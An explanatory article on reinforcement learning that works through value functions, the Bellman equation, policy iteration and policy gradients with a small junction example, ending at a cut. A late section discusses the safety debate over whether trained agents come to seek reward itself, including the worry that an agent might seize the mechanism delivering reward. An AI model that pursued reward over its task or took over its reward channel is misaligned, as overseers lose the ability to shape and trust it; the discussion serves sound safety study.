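# How reinforcement learning uses value functions to rank states and improve behaviour

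## What is the value of a state, and how does it differ from reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward over time. In supervised learning, which is more common, every training example comes with the correct answer. A reinforcement learner gets only a number after each action, a rating of that action that doesn't show whether another would have been better. Most methods therefore estimate a value function, which scores each situation by the total reward the program can expect from there on. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the central role of value estimation "arguably the most important thing" learned about the subject in six decades.

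### Agent, state, action, reward and policy

The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. If the policy is random, π(a|s) is the probability of picking action a in state s.

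One of Sutton and Barto's examples is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, return to its base and recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Recharging gets a reward of 0, but it may still be the best action because it lets the robot search later, a benefit that the reward for that step doesn't include.

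Such a setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's chance of finding cans depended on which rooms it had already searched, battery charge alone would not meet this condition, and the designer would have to add the list of searched rooms to the state.

### Return and the discount factor

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its future rewards, with later ones scaled down. For an agent at time t,

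G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where R_{t+1} is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step adds 10 to the return, the same reward one step later adds 9, and two steps later 8.1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

Discounting makes it possible to compare returns in tasks that never end. Without it, an agent that receives a reward of 1 on every step and an agent that receives 2 would both have an infinite return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first agent's return is 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and the second's is 20.

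Many tasks do end, though, such as when a game finishes or a robot gets out of a maze. The run up to that point is called an episode. The undiscounted sum of its rewards is finite and often adequate, but it can leave out something the designer cares about. Sutton and Barto give an exercise about a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping and 0 on every other step. The designer doesn't discount the rewards and finds that the robot gets no better at escaping. Every run that ends in an escape has a return of 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand. A discount factor below 1 would give quicker escapes a higher return, and so would a reward of −1 for each step spent in the maze.

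### The junction example

A small example problem has four states, S, A, B and C, and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent starts at S, which has two ways out.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | near | 2 | A, where the episode ends |
| S | far | 0 | B |
| B | stop | 1 | the episode ends |
| B | go | 0 | C |
| C | (only one) | 10 | the episode ends |

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at S and again at B. Half the time it goes near, for a return of 2. A quarter of the time it goes far and stops, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the remaining quarter it goes far, continues to C and collects the 10 after a two-step delay, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Its average return is therefore 1 + 0.225 + 2.025 = 3.25.

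### State value, action value and advantage

That average is the value of S. In general the state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[G_t | the state at time t is s].

E stands for the expected value, the average over all the outcomes that chance and the policy's randomness might produce. A state in which the episode has ended has a value of 0 because no reward can follow it, so V(A) = 0.

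The value of a state depends on the agent's policy. At B, the coin-tossing agent gets 1 half the time and 10, discounted to 9, the other half, so V(B) = 5. If the agent always stopped at B, the value would be 1, and if it always went on, the value would be 9. Only the agent's behaviour at B differs between the three cases. A complete statement of a state's value therefore names the policy, although people in the field often leave it to the context.

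The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The first action is thus fixed, whatever the policy would have picked. For the coin-tossing policy:

- Q(S, near) = 2 and Q(S, far) = 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5
- Q(B, stop) = 1 and Q(B, go) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

A state's value is the average of its action values, weighted by the probability that the policy picks each action. The average of 2 and 4.5 is again 3.25.

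The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. (This A is unrelated to state A in the example.) Going far at S has an advantage of 1.25 and going near has −1.25. At B the advantages are 4 and −4. The advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, always sum to zero because V(s) is the weighted average of the Q-values. C has only one action, so the advantage there is 0 even though its reward is the largest in the problem.

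### The Bellman equation

Listing every route and averaging works for a problem with three routes. It soon stops working, since each new choice multiplies the number of routes, and in a task with loops there is no end to them. A way round this comes from the definition of return. Every term after the first contains a factor γ, so

G_t = R_{t+1} + γ(R_{t+2} + γR_{t+3} + …) = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}.

The return now is the next reward plus the discounted return one step later. Taking the expected value of both sides, for an agent in state s, gives

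V(s) = E[R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1} | the state at time t is s].

Now suppose that the next state turns out to be s′. The expected return from there is V(s′), by the definition of state value. The Markov condition does some work at this step: if the past could affect the future by some path other than the state, the expected return from s′ would depend on how the agent had arrived, and no single number V(s′) could stand in for it. With the condition in place, what remains is to average over the actions that the policy might pick and over the outcomes that might follow:

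V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

Here p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. The inner sum is Q(s,a). The full equation is called the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and it relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it.

In the junction example the equation lets one start at the end and work backwards:

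- V(C) = 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10
- V(B) = ½ × (1 + 0) + ½ × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 5
- V(S) = ½ × (2 + 0) + ½ × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 3.25

The last figure equals the average over the three routes, as it must, but we did not need to trace the steps after B to calculate it for S, because B's value of 5 already accounts for everything that could happen after B.

If an agent can return to a state it has left, the values can't always be worked out one at a time, backwards from a last state. Instead, each state gives one equation with its own value as an unknown, and the equations must be solved together. They have exactly one solution if γ is below 1, or if the policy is certain to end the episode eventually from every state. Sutton and Barto do this for a 5×5 grid on which the agent moves north, south, east or west at random, with γ = 0.9. The middle cell has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values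 of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4. A move from the middle cell gives no reward, so its value should be 0.9 times the average of its neighbours' values, which is 0.675 and rounds to the 0.7 printed in the book.

### Highest value, not highest reward

We can now compare how values and rewards rank the states. The coin-tossing agent's expected next reward is 10 at C, 1 at S (the average of 2 and 0) and 0.5 at B (the average of 1 and 0).

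| State | Expected next reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 |
| S | 1 | 3.25 |

The states rank C, S, B by next reward and C, B, S by value. B has the lowest next reward but is second best for the episode as a whole, because it is one move from C.

Sutton and Barto conclude that we seek actions leading to "states of highest value, not highest reward", because those actions bring the most reward over the long run. At S, an agent that considered only the next reward would go near and collect 2, but going far is worth 4.5 once the value of B is counted. If anything, 4.5 is too low, since it assumes that the agent will keep tossing a coin at B and so give up the chance of the 10 half the time. Explaining why such choices improve behaviour in general, and not only at S, requires a separate argument.

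Rewards can fail to order states at all. In the textbook's golf example, every stroke gives a reward of −1 until the ball is in the hole, whether the player hits from the tee, the fairway or the edge of the cup. For a player who uses only a putter, the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still needed, which is −1 anywhere on the green, −2 within putting range of the green, and −6 at the tee. The value in the sand is minus infinity because a putter cannot get the ball out.

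In the random walk on the grid, a cell's value can be lower or higher than the immediate reward for leaving it. Any move out of one special cell gives a reward of 10, and any move out of another gives 5. All other moves give 0, except that trying to step off the grid gives −1. The first special cell has a value of only 8.8, because leaving it puts the agent on the bottom edge, where a random walker keeps bumping into the boundary. The second has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because the agent lands in a cell with positive value.

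Sutton and Barto regard rewards as primary and values as secondary, because values are predictions of reward and would not exist without it. The junction example illustrates this. If C gave a reward of 0 instead of 10, with the policy and the rewards at S and B unchanged, V(C) would drop to 0. V(B) would fall from 5 to 0.5, because most of B's value comes from leading to C, and V(S) would fall from 3.25 to 1.225. The order from highest to lowest value would change from C, B, S to S, B, C.

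Adding 10 to every reward in the example, so that near gives 12, far gives 10, and so on, is a subtler change with a similar effect. In a task that never ends, every state's value would rise by the same amount, 10/(1 − γ), and the order would stay the same. But the example has episodes that end, and the agent collects the extra 10 more times in a longer episode. V(C) becomes 20, V(S) 19.775 and V(B) 19.5, so S now ranks above B. Whoever sets the rewards for a task with an ending is therefore also setting, perhaps without noticing, how much it is worth to keep the episode going.

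The environment gives the agent rewards directly, but the agent has to work values out, either from full knowledge of the probabilities p, as above, or by estimating them from experience. Values are not strictly necessary. Evolutionary methods try out many whole policies, keep those that collect the most reward, vary them at random and try again, without ever estimating the value of a state. Sutton and Barto grant that these methods can work well when good policies are common or easy to find, or when there is plenty of time to search, and that they have an advantage when the agent cannot observe the complete state. But they object that such methods waste information, because each run yields a single score, and information about which states the agent passed through and which actions it took there is not used. In the junction example, a score of 8.1 would count in favour of the entire policy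 that produced it, whereas the action values assign credit more precisely, with the larger share going to the decision to go on at B.

### Where the idea came from

The objection to searching through whole policies predates reinforcement learning. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) considered decisions made in several stages, such as when to replace machinery or how much stock to buy. The classical approach listed every possible sequence of decisions, computed the return from each and took the largest, which is impractical for more than a moderate number of stages. Bellman instead looked for a rule that gives the decision in terms of the current state. The rule rests on what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones must be the best possible for the state it led to.

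One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines, holding amounts x and y, and a single machine. In the first mine, the machine digs out a fraction r of the gold with probability p, and otherwise it breaks for good. In the second, the fraction is s and the probability is q. If f(x, y) is the most gold one can expect before the machine breaks, then f(x, y) is the larger of p[rx + f((1 − r)x, y)] and q[sy + f(x, (1 − s)y)]. Each bracket contains an immediate gain plus the value of the next state, as in the equation for V(s). But Bellman's equation takes the best decision, while the equation for V(s) averages over the choices of a fixed policy. He published a book on the method in 1957. In *A Markovian decision process*, published the same year, Bellman (1957) studied a recurrence of this type that arose from a problem in replacing industrial equipment. Sutton and Barto credit him with introducing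 the Markov decision process.

Work on games separately led to a similar idea. Claude Shannon suggested in 1950 that a computer could play chess using a function that scores positions, and that it might improve by adjusting the function as it played. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, applied this idea to checkers on an IBM 704. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting boards by adding up weighted measures, such as the balance of pieces and the freedom to move. He pointed out that the program needed this score only because it could not look ahead to the end of the game.

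Samuel also ran into the maze robot's problem. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so nearly every move had a winning score and the program could delay the win indefinitely. He reduced the score slightly for each move between the scored position and the current one, so that a quick win outscored a slow one. A discount factor below 1 has the same effect. In the version that learned its own weights, the program compared a position's score with the score that look-ahead produced a move later, and changed the weights to bring the earlier score closer to the later one. Samuel fixed the weight on the balance of pieces by hand because it defined the task, and he noted that reversing its sign would have made the program learn to give its pieces away.

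The two lines of work had little to do with each other for about thirty years. Sutton and Barto say they fully merged in 1989, when Chris Watkins developed Q-learning, a method for learning action values from experience. Many researchers call the action-value function the Q-function because of his work, though Shannon had already proposed a function of a position and a move in 1950, to decide which chess moves were worth examining further.

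## Why does choosing actions by state value improve an agent's behaviour?

In the junction example, going far at S is worth 4.5 to the coin-tossing agent, against an average of 3.25. But an action value assumes that the agent departs from its policy only once. It doesn't tell us what happens if the agent goes far every time it comes to S, or if it also changes its behaviour at B. A short theorem shows that several such changes can be made at once without spoiling one another.

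### The policy improvement theorem

Take an old policy π and a new policy π′, and let a subscript show which policy a value belongs to. Write π′(s) for the action that the new policy takes in state s. Suppose that

Q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s.

In words, taking the new action once and then following the old policy is never worse than following the old policy throughout. It follows that

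V_π′(s) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s,

so the new policy is at least as good as the old one wherever the agent starts. If the first inequality is strict in some state, the second is strict in that state too.

To see why, imagine an agent that follows the new policy for a few steps and then goes back to the old one for good. With no new steps at all, its expected return from s is V_π(s). With one new step it is Q_π(s, π′(s)), which by assumption is no lower. After that step the agent is in some state s₁, from which it expects V_π(s₁). Now let it put off its return to the old policy by one more step. Instead of V_π(s₁) it expects Q_π(s₁, π′(s₁)), which is again no lower, whatever state s₁ turned out to be. Every further postponement works the same way. In symbols, with r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards that the new policy collects:

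V_π(s) ≤ Q_π(s, π′(s))
= E[r₁ + γV_π(s₁)]
≤ E[r₁ + γQ_π(s₁, π′(s₁))]
= E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V_π(s₂)]
≤ …
≤ E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = V_π′(s)

After n steps under the new policy, the old policy affects only the last term, γⁿV_π(s_n). That term shrinks towards zero as n grows if γ is below 1, and it disappears when an episode ends. The remaining terms give the expected return of an agent that never switches back to the old policy.

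The greedy policy always meets the theorem's condition, because the highest action value in a state can't be lower than the weighted average of all the action values there. For the coin-tossing agent, the greedy policy is to go far at S and go on at B. Its value at S is 8.1, compared with 4.5 for a single departure. Sutton and Barto say that the theorem also holds for random policies, and that if several actions tie for the highest value, the new policy can split its probability among them in any way.

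### Why a policy that cannot be improved is optimal

Suppose that the greedy step brings no gain in any state. Then no action anywhere has a higher value than the old policy's average, since such an action would have produced a gain in its own state. So V_π(s) equals the highest action value in every state:

V(s) = max_a Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

This is the Bellman optimality equation, the general form of the one for the two gold mines.

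A policy π whose values satisfy this equation is optimal, which can be proved by reversing the inequalities in the proof of the theorem. Under π, any action that another policy μ takes in state s has a value of at most V_π(s), because V_π(s) is the maximum over all actions. An agent that follows μ for one step and then π therefore does no better than one that follows π throughout. Similarly, following μ for two steps before switching to π is no better than following it for one, three steps are no better than two, and so on, so V_μ(s) ≤ V_π(s) in every state.

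Many search methods get stuck when no single change helps, even though a combination of changes would. Greedy policy improvement can't get stuck this way if it has exact values for every state. If a better policy exists, at least one state has an action with a positive advantage, and the greedy step will find it.

### Policy iteration on the junction example

Ronald Howard's 1960 policy iteration algorithm repeats two steps. Policy evaluation computes the value of each state under the current policy, and policy improvement then switches to the greedy policy for those values. The algorithm stops when policy improvement leaves the policy unchanged. If there are finitely many states and actions, it must stop, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each round produces a strictly better one until no better one exists.

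Start the junction agent on a poor policy, near at S and stop at B:

| Policy | V(S) | V(B) | Q(S, near) | Q(S, far) | Q(B, stop) | Q(B, go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near, stop | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| near, go | 2 | 9 | 2 | 8.1 | 1 | 9 |
| far, go | 8.1 | 9 | 2 | 8.1 | 1 | 9 |

In round one, the agent compares 2 with 0.9 at S and keeps choosing near. This is correct at that point, since B is worth only 1 to an agent that stops there. At B, it compares 1 with 9 and switches from stop to go. In round two, B is worth 9, so far is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 at S, compared with 2 for near, and the agent switches to far. A third evaluation leads to no further changes.

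Round one did not raise the return from S, because it improved the decision in a state the agent never visited. The agent still went near and collected 2. A method that changed one decision at a time and scored whole policies by their return from S would have measured no gain from this change. The best policy requires two changes, and neither improves that score on its own: "near, go" scores 2, the same as the starting policy, and "far, stop" scores 0.9, which is worse.

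Policy evaluation can take a long time in a large problem because the agent has to solve for the value of every state before it changes any action. Value iteration shortens this by applying the Bellman optimality equation once per sweep through the states, setting each V(s) to the highest sum of reward and discounted next value under the current estimates. If every estimate in the junction example starts at 0, the first sweep gives V(C) = 10, V(B) = 1 and V(S) = 2. The second raises V(B) to 9 and the third raises V(S) to 8.1, as the effect of the large reward moves back one state per sweep. If the agent instead updates C, B and S in that order and uses each new estimate immediately, it needs only one sweep.

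Sutton and Barto use value iteration to solve a gambling problem. A gambler bets on flips of a coin that comes up heads with probability 0.4, and stops on reaching 100 dollars or running out of money. The only reward is 1 for reaching 100, so the value of a sum of money is the probability of winning from there. Under the policy they find, a gambler with 50 dollars stakes it all on one flip, but a gambler with 51 doesn't. Many other policies do equally well because several stakes often tie for the highest value, but the optimal values are unique.

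Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states, so one sweep of value iteration through all of them would take over three million years at a million updates a second. But a program can update states in any order, and can update the ones that matter for good play most often. The values still converge to the correct ones as long as the program never permanently stops updating any state.

### How many rounds does it take?

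Sutton and Barto illustrate a single round of improvement on a 4×4 grid. The episode ends in either of two opposite corners, every move gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting, so a cell's value is minus the expected number of moves to one of those corners. For an agent that moves at random, the values range from −14 next to an end corner to −22 in the other two corners. The greedy policy for those values reaches an end corner in one, two or three moves from every cell, so its values are −1, −2 and −3, and it is already optimal. Moving at random is a very bad way to reach an end corner, but its values still lead to a good policy because the cells from which a random agent takes longer are generally further away.

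The values didn't have to be accurate for the greedy policy to be optimal. In the book's calculation, which started from zero and updated the values in repeated sweeps, the greedy policy was already optimal after three sweeps. The estimates were then between −2.4 and −3.0, while the final values are between −14 and −22.

In a larger example, a manager runs two car-rental sites, earns 10 dollars per rental, and can move up to five cars between the sites overnight at 2 dollars each. Each site holds up to 20 cars, so there are 441 states, and the number of possible policies has more than 400 digits. Policy iteration started with a policy of never moving a car and reached an optimal policy after four improvements.

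Theorists have tried to explain this speed for decades. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of rounds grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Scherrer, in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, gave a bound for Howard's version, which changes every state that has a better action. With n states and m actions in each, it stops after at most

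n(m − 1) ⌈ (1/(1 − γ)) log(1/(1 − γ)) ⌉

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the car-rental problem, with 11 actions and γ = 0.9, this comes to 105,840. That is tiny next to the number of policies and enormous next to four. The bound also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and there the worst cases are bad. Fearnley (2010), in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, constructed decision processes on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the problem, for agents that maximise total or average reward without discounting. Melekopoglou and Condon, in *On the Complexity of the Policy Improvement Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, had found exponential worst cases for four other variants of the algorithm.

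*An exponential lower-bound for the Policy iteration algorithm on discounted MDPs* (Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers, 2012) extended the exponential result to discounted problems. Christ and Yannakakis (2023) explain that this extension applies only when the discount factor γ is exponentially close to 1, and that the polynomial bound still holds if 1 − γ is not that small. For problems without chance, the worst case is still unknown. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi et al.) proves that, when the objective is average reward, the worst case for such problems needs at least a number of rounds roughly proportional to the size of the input, while the best known upper bound is exponential. The paper also notes that Howard's algorithm does well in practice. The exponential cases come from specially built problems, so they are more useful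 for showing the limits of what can be guaranteed about policy iteration than for estimating how long it usually takes.

### Partial changes and the performance difference lemma

An agent can improve by choosing the better action more often, even if it doesn't always choose it. Suppose the coin-tossing agent behaves as before at S but goes on at B three times out of four instead of half the time. V(B) rises from 5 to 7, and V(S) from 3.25 to 4.15. If the values are exact, any shift of probability towards actions with a positive advantage meets the condition of the improvement theorem.

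The theorem has nothing to offer, however, when a new policy looks better in some states and worse in others. Compare "near, stop" directly with "far, go". By the values of the old policy, going far at S is a mistake, worth 0.9 against 2, and yet the new policy earns 8.1. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used an exact formula for the gap between any two policies, which researchers now call the performance difference lemma:

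V_π′(s) − V_π(s) = E_π′[A_π(s₀, a₀) + γA_π(s₁, a₁) + γ²A_π(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

The right-hand side is the discounted sum of the advantages of the actions an agent takes under the new policy, each measured against the old policy. The equation holds because most of the terms cancel. On average, each advantage equals the next reward, plus γ times the old value of the next state, minus the old value of the current state. In the discounted sum, the old value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the discounted rewards, which on average sum to V_π′(s), and the first term, −V_π(s).

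For the change from "near, stop" to "far, go", the advantages are 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 at S and 9 − 1 = 8 at B. The lemma gives −1.1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.1, which equals 8.1 − 2. The new choice at S is worse according to the old policy's values, but the discounted gain at B more than makes up for the loss.

The expectation in the lemma is taken over the states that the *new* policy visits, but an agent that has only followed the old policy has data only on the states the old policy visits. If it weights the advantages by how often it visited each state under the old policy, it can badly misjudge the effect of a large change in policy.

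In the junction example, weighting advantages by the old policy's visits can make a harmful change look like a large gain. Suppose the agent goes near 90% of the time and always goes on at B, so that V(S) = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 2.61. Since it rarely sees B, it may estimate the action values there poorly and adopt a new policy that always goes far and always stops. The true advantages of these actions are 8.1 − 2.61 = 5.49 at S and 1 − 9 = −8 at B. The old policy reaches B only one time in ten, so weighting the advantages by its visits gives a gain of 5.49 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 8 = 4.77. But the new policy reaches B every time, so the true change in value is 5.49 − 0.9 × 8 = −1.71.

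If the agent mixes the two policies, weighting the new action probabilities by α and the old ones by 1 − α, the value of S is 2.61 + 4.77α − 6.48α².

| Weight of the new policy (α) | V(S) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.61 |
| 0.1 | 3.02 |
| 0.4 | 3.48 |
| 0.7 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

A small step in this direction improves the agent's behaviour, but a full step makes it worse. For small α the agent visits roughly the same states as before, so the old visits give a good estimate of the gain, 4.77 per unit of α. The squared term is the loss from the shift in visits, as the agent reaches B more often and is more likely to stop there when it does.

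Kakade and Langford used this idea in conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that mixes a new policy into the old one with a limited weight. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains more generally that old action values give a good estimate of a new policy's performance when the two policies lead to similar states, and that keeping the policies similar is one way to ensure this. If the values are exact, an agent can take the full greedy step. In large problems it has to estimate them, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that the estimation errors can make policy iteration oscillate or diverge even with unlimited data.

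### The policy gradient theorem

If each step becomes very small, the lemma turns into a formula for a slope. Suppose that a policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and write J(θ) for its expected return from the starting state. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that return fastest. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues published in 1999, gives it as

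∇J(θ) = E_π[Σ_t γᵗ A_π(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)].

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely in that state, and the advantage is its weight. A training step therefore makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable in the states the agent visits. The theorem follows from the lemma because, for a very small change of parameters, the change in how often the agent visits each state contributes only a squared term, which doesn't affect the gradient. Replacing the advantage with the action value Q gives the same gradient on average. The two differ by V(s), which is the same for every action and so has no average effect, because the action probabilities must still sum to 1.

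In the junction example let p be the probability of going far at S and q the probability of going on at B. The expected return is

J = 2(1 − p) + 0.9p(1 + 8q).

At p = q = ½, the slope with respect to p is Q(S, far) − Q(S, near) = 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The slope with respect to q is 3.6, which is the difference between the two action values at B (8) multiplied by the discount (0.9) and the probability that the agent reaches B (½). Both slopes are positive, so the agent gradually moves towards "far, go".

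REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, estimates the gradient from complete runs and uses the observed return in place of the action value. PPO and GRPO, which many developers use to train language models, are also policy gradient methods.

The gradual version gives up some of the guarantees of policy iteration. Suppose the agent starts again from "near, stop", where p = q = 0. The slope with respect to p is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so choosing "far" more often would lower the return. The slope with respect to q is 0, because the agent never visits B and its choice there doesn't affect the return from S. Following the gradient therefore leaves the policy unchanged. Policy iteration moved away from this policy in its first round because it improved the choice at B even though the agent never went there.

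An agent can also get stuck with a poor policy when its class of policies is restricted. A table has a separate entry for each state, so the agent can change one without affecting the rest, but a neural network shares parameters between states. Suppose the agent can't tell S from B and has a single probability x of taking the second action listed, which is far at S and go at B. Its expected return is then 2 − 1.1x + 7.2x². Always taking the second action gives 8.1, the best possible return. But the slope is negative below x = 0.076, so an agent that starts there and follows the slope reduces x to 0 and stays at a return of 2. It would need to change B first and S afterwards, as policy iteration did, but no policy in its class changes B alone.

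*Local Policy Search in a Convex Space* (Scherrer and Geist, 2014) describes this kind of local search among parameterised policies as a popular approach for state spaces too large for a table. Whether an agent gets stuck also depends on where its episodes begin. If half of them started at B, the slope of the average return at x = 0 would be ½ × (−1.1) + ½ × 8 = 3.45, and the agent would escape the local optimum. Theorems showing that a local optimum is global therefore assume that training covers the states a good policy would visit.

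### Does the agent aim at reward?

So far, "better" has meant only a higher expected return. People often also say that the agent aims at reward or tries to maximize it. How well that description fits depends partly on whether values are compared when the agent acts or only during training.

Some programs do compare them when they act. In policy rollout, the program has a simulator and a base policy that takes little compute. From its current state, it simulates each possible action followed by the base policy, averages the returns and takes the action with the highest average. Issakkimuthu, Fern and Tadepalli (2019) note in *The Choice Function Framework for Online Policy Improvement* that this is the improvement step of policy iteration, carried out only for the states that the program meets. It has the same guarantee and the same limitation, since it evaluates a change to only one decision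 at a time. With "near, stop" as its base policy, a rollout agent at S compares 2 with 0.9 and goes near. It would find the 8.1 only if it searched one decision deeper and also considered going on at B.

Searching deeper can make an agent perform worse. Issakkimuthu and colleagues construct a problem in which the base policy earns a return of 10 and a search on top of it earns 0, even though the search has a perfect model, exact values for the states where it stops looking, and the base policy's action among its options at every point. The agent could reach a reward of 600, but the search leaves out part of the tree to save computation. The only route to the 600 that it still considers begins with an action that returns the agent to the same state. The agent takes that action, builds the same tree again, and repeats the action forever.

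Two conditions together provably prevent this when the values are exact. The search must always include the base policy's action, and any action it includes late on a path must also be one it would include if the first step of the path were removed. In the counterexample, the program never obtains the largest return, even though it searches for it at every step.

Other agents don't compare values when they act. A network trained by policy gradient takes in a state and outputs action probabilities. A critic's value estimates helped set the network's weights, but developers can delete the critic after training without changing what the network does. Suppose two agents have both learned to go far and then on to C, and C's reward drops from 10 to 0. The one that searches with an up-to-date model compares 2 for near with 0.9 for far at S, and goes near. The one that follows a stored rule keeps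 going to C and collects nothing until someone retrains it.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) uses this difference to argue against a common expectation among AI safety researchers that a very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning would come to want reward for its own sake and might, for example, seize control of the mechanism that delivers it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without the reward. He claims that training doesn't generally produce such agents, and that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for strengthening certain behaviour than as a statement of what is good. A 2023 note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

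Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, which were presumably about trash, bins and grasping. Suppose the robot later learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Pressing would strengthen the habit of pressing, but the robot currently makes decisions using computations about trash, and nothing in them favours a stronger habit of pressing. Turner adds that a robot that wanted to clear trash would have a reason not to press the button, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about trash.

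Value iteration carries a large reward back from any state, however remote, until the agent heads for it. The convergence theorems therefore seem to contradict the conclusion above, but Turner answers that they assume an agent that tries everything. If they applied to people, he argues, anyone would end up crossing the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so no sensible agent explores that way. The gradient at "near, stop" has a similar limit on a small scale, because an agent that never visits B learns nothing about the 10 beyond it.

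Another objection is that training selects for high reward and so should select for agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward. He points to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who mostly pursue other things.

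This reply works as long as reward and task coincide. When they differ during training, an agent that chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will outscore one that sticks to the task, and gradient steps will reinforce that behaviour. The essay's defence then depends entirely on the agent's exploration, because the agent must either never come across the difference or deliberately avoid it. That may hold for a robot and a guarded button, but it is a much stronger assumption for an agent that trains on thousands of tasks with imperfect scoring.

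Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training on a wide range of tasks could itself favour a single goal that applies in every context, because training strengthens widely useful patterns of thought more often. Turner had considered a version of this argument, in which an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets. Both tasks could strengthen its thoughts about reward, but only one could strengthen its thoughts about mazes. He answered that the same training selects equally for agents that simply do each rewarded activity. Neither argument establishes the relative strength of these pressures in a real network.

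The writer Gwern objects on different grounds in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the essay, arguing that a training method that involves no planning can produce a network that plans. Suppose there are two levers and only the left one pays. A simple network with no input, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull left. If the levers then swap, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behaviour. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can instead receive its past rewards as input and train through many such swaps. After a swap, it then pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times before switching, although its weights are frozen. In effect, it has learned to estimate which lever pays and to choose accordingly.

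The example shows that we can't infer what a trained network does from its training algorithm alone. It is less clear that the recurrent network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In the lever problem, collecting the reward is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the reward and the task. It uses its reward history as evidence, much as the robot might use a glimpse of the bin.

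Another contributor to the discussion argues that programs like AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, do optimise reward, because they search through future positions and pick moves by estimated value plus a bonus for exploration. The same applies to a program that generates several answers with a language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Turner's note about policy gradients does not rule out such cases. Two systems with the same policy network can therefore differ in whether they optimise reward, depending on whether they also run a search.

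Some of the dispute is over the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that an agent steers towards from the measure of success that shapes the agent. Once training ends, the measure no longer affects the agent, but the agent continues to steer. If an agent keeps learning while it acts, as people do, the measure continues to shape it as it steers. In these terms, the return is always the measure of success in reinforcement learning, and experiments are needed to find out what a trained agent steers towards.

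Language models make the experiment more urgent. Turner's robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, at least early on, but a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner's 2022 essay did not analyse this case, and he has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought. A useful test would have to separate reward from the task by offering the model one without the other, because a model that seeks reward and a model that aims to do the task behave the same way when doing the task earns the reward.

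## When does the order of states decide the best action, and when does it not?

Policy improvement picks the action with the highest action value. That value depends on the reward for the step, the discount factor and the values of the states that may come next. An agent that knows how the states rank, but not their values, can therefore identify the best action in some problems but not in others.

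### Where the order is enough

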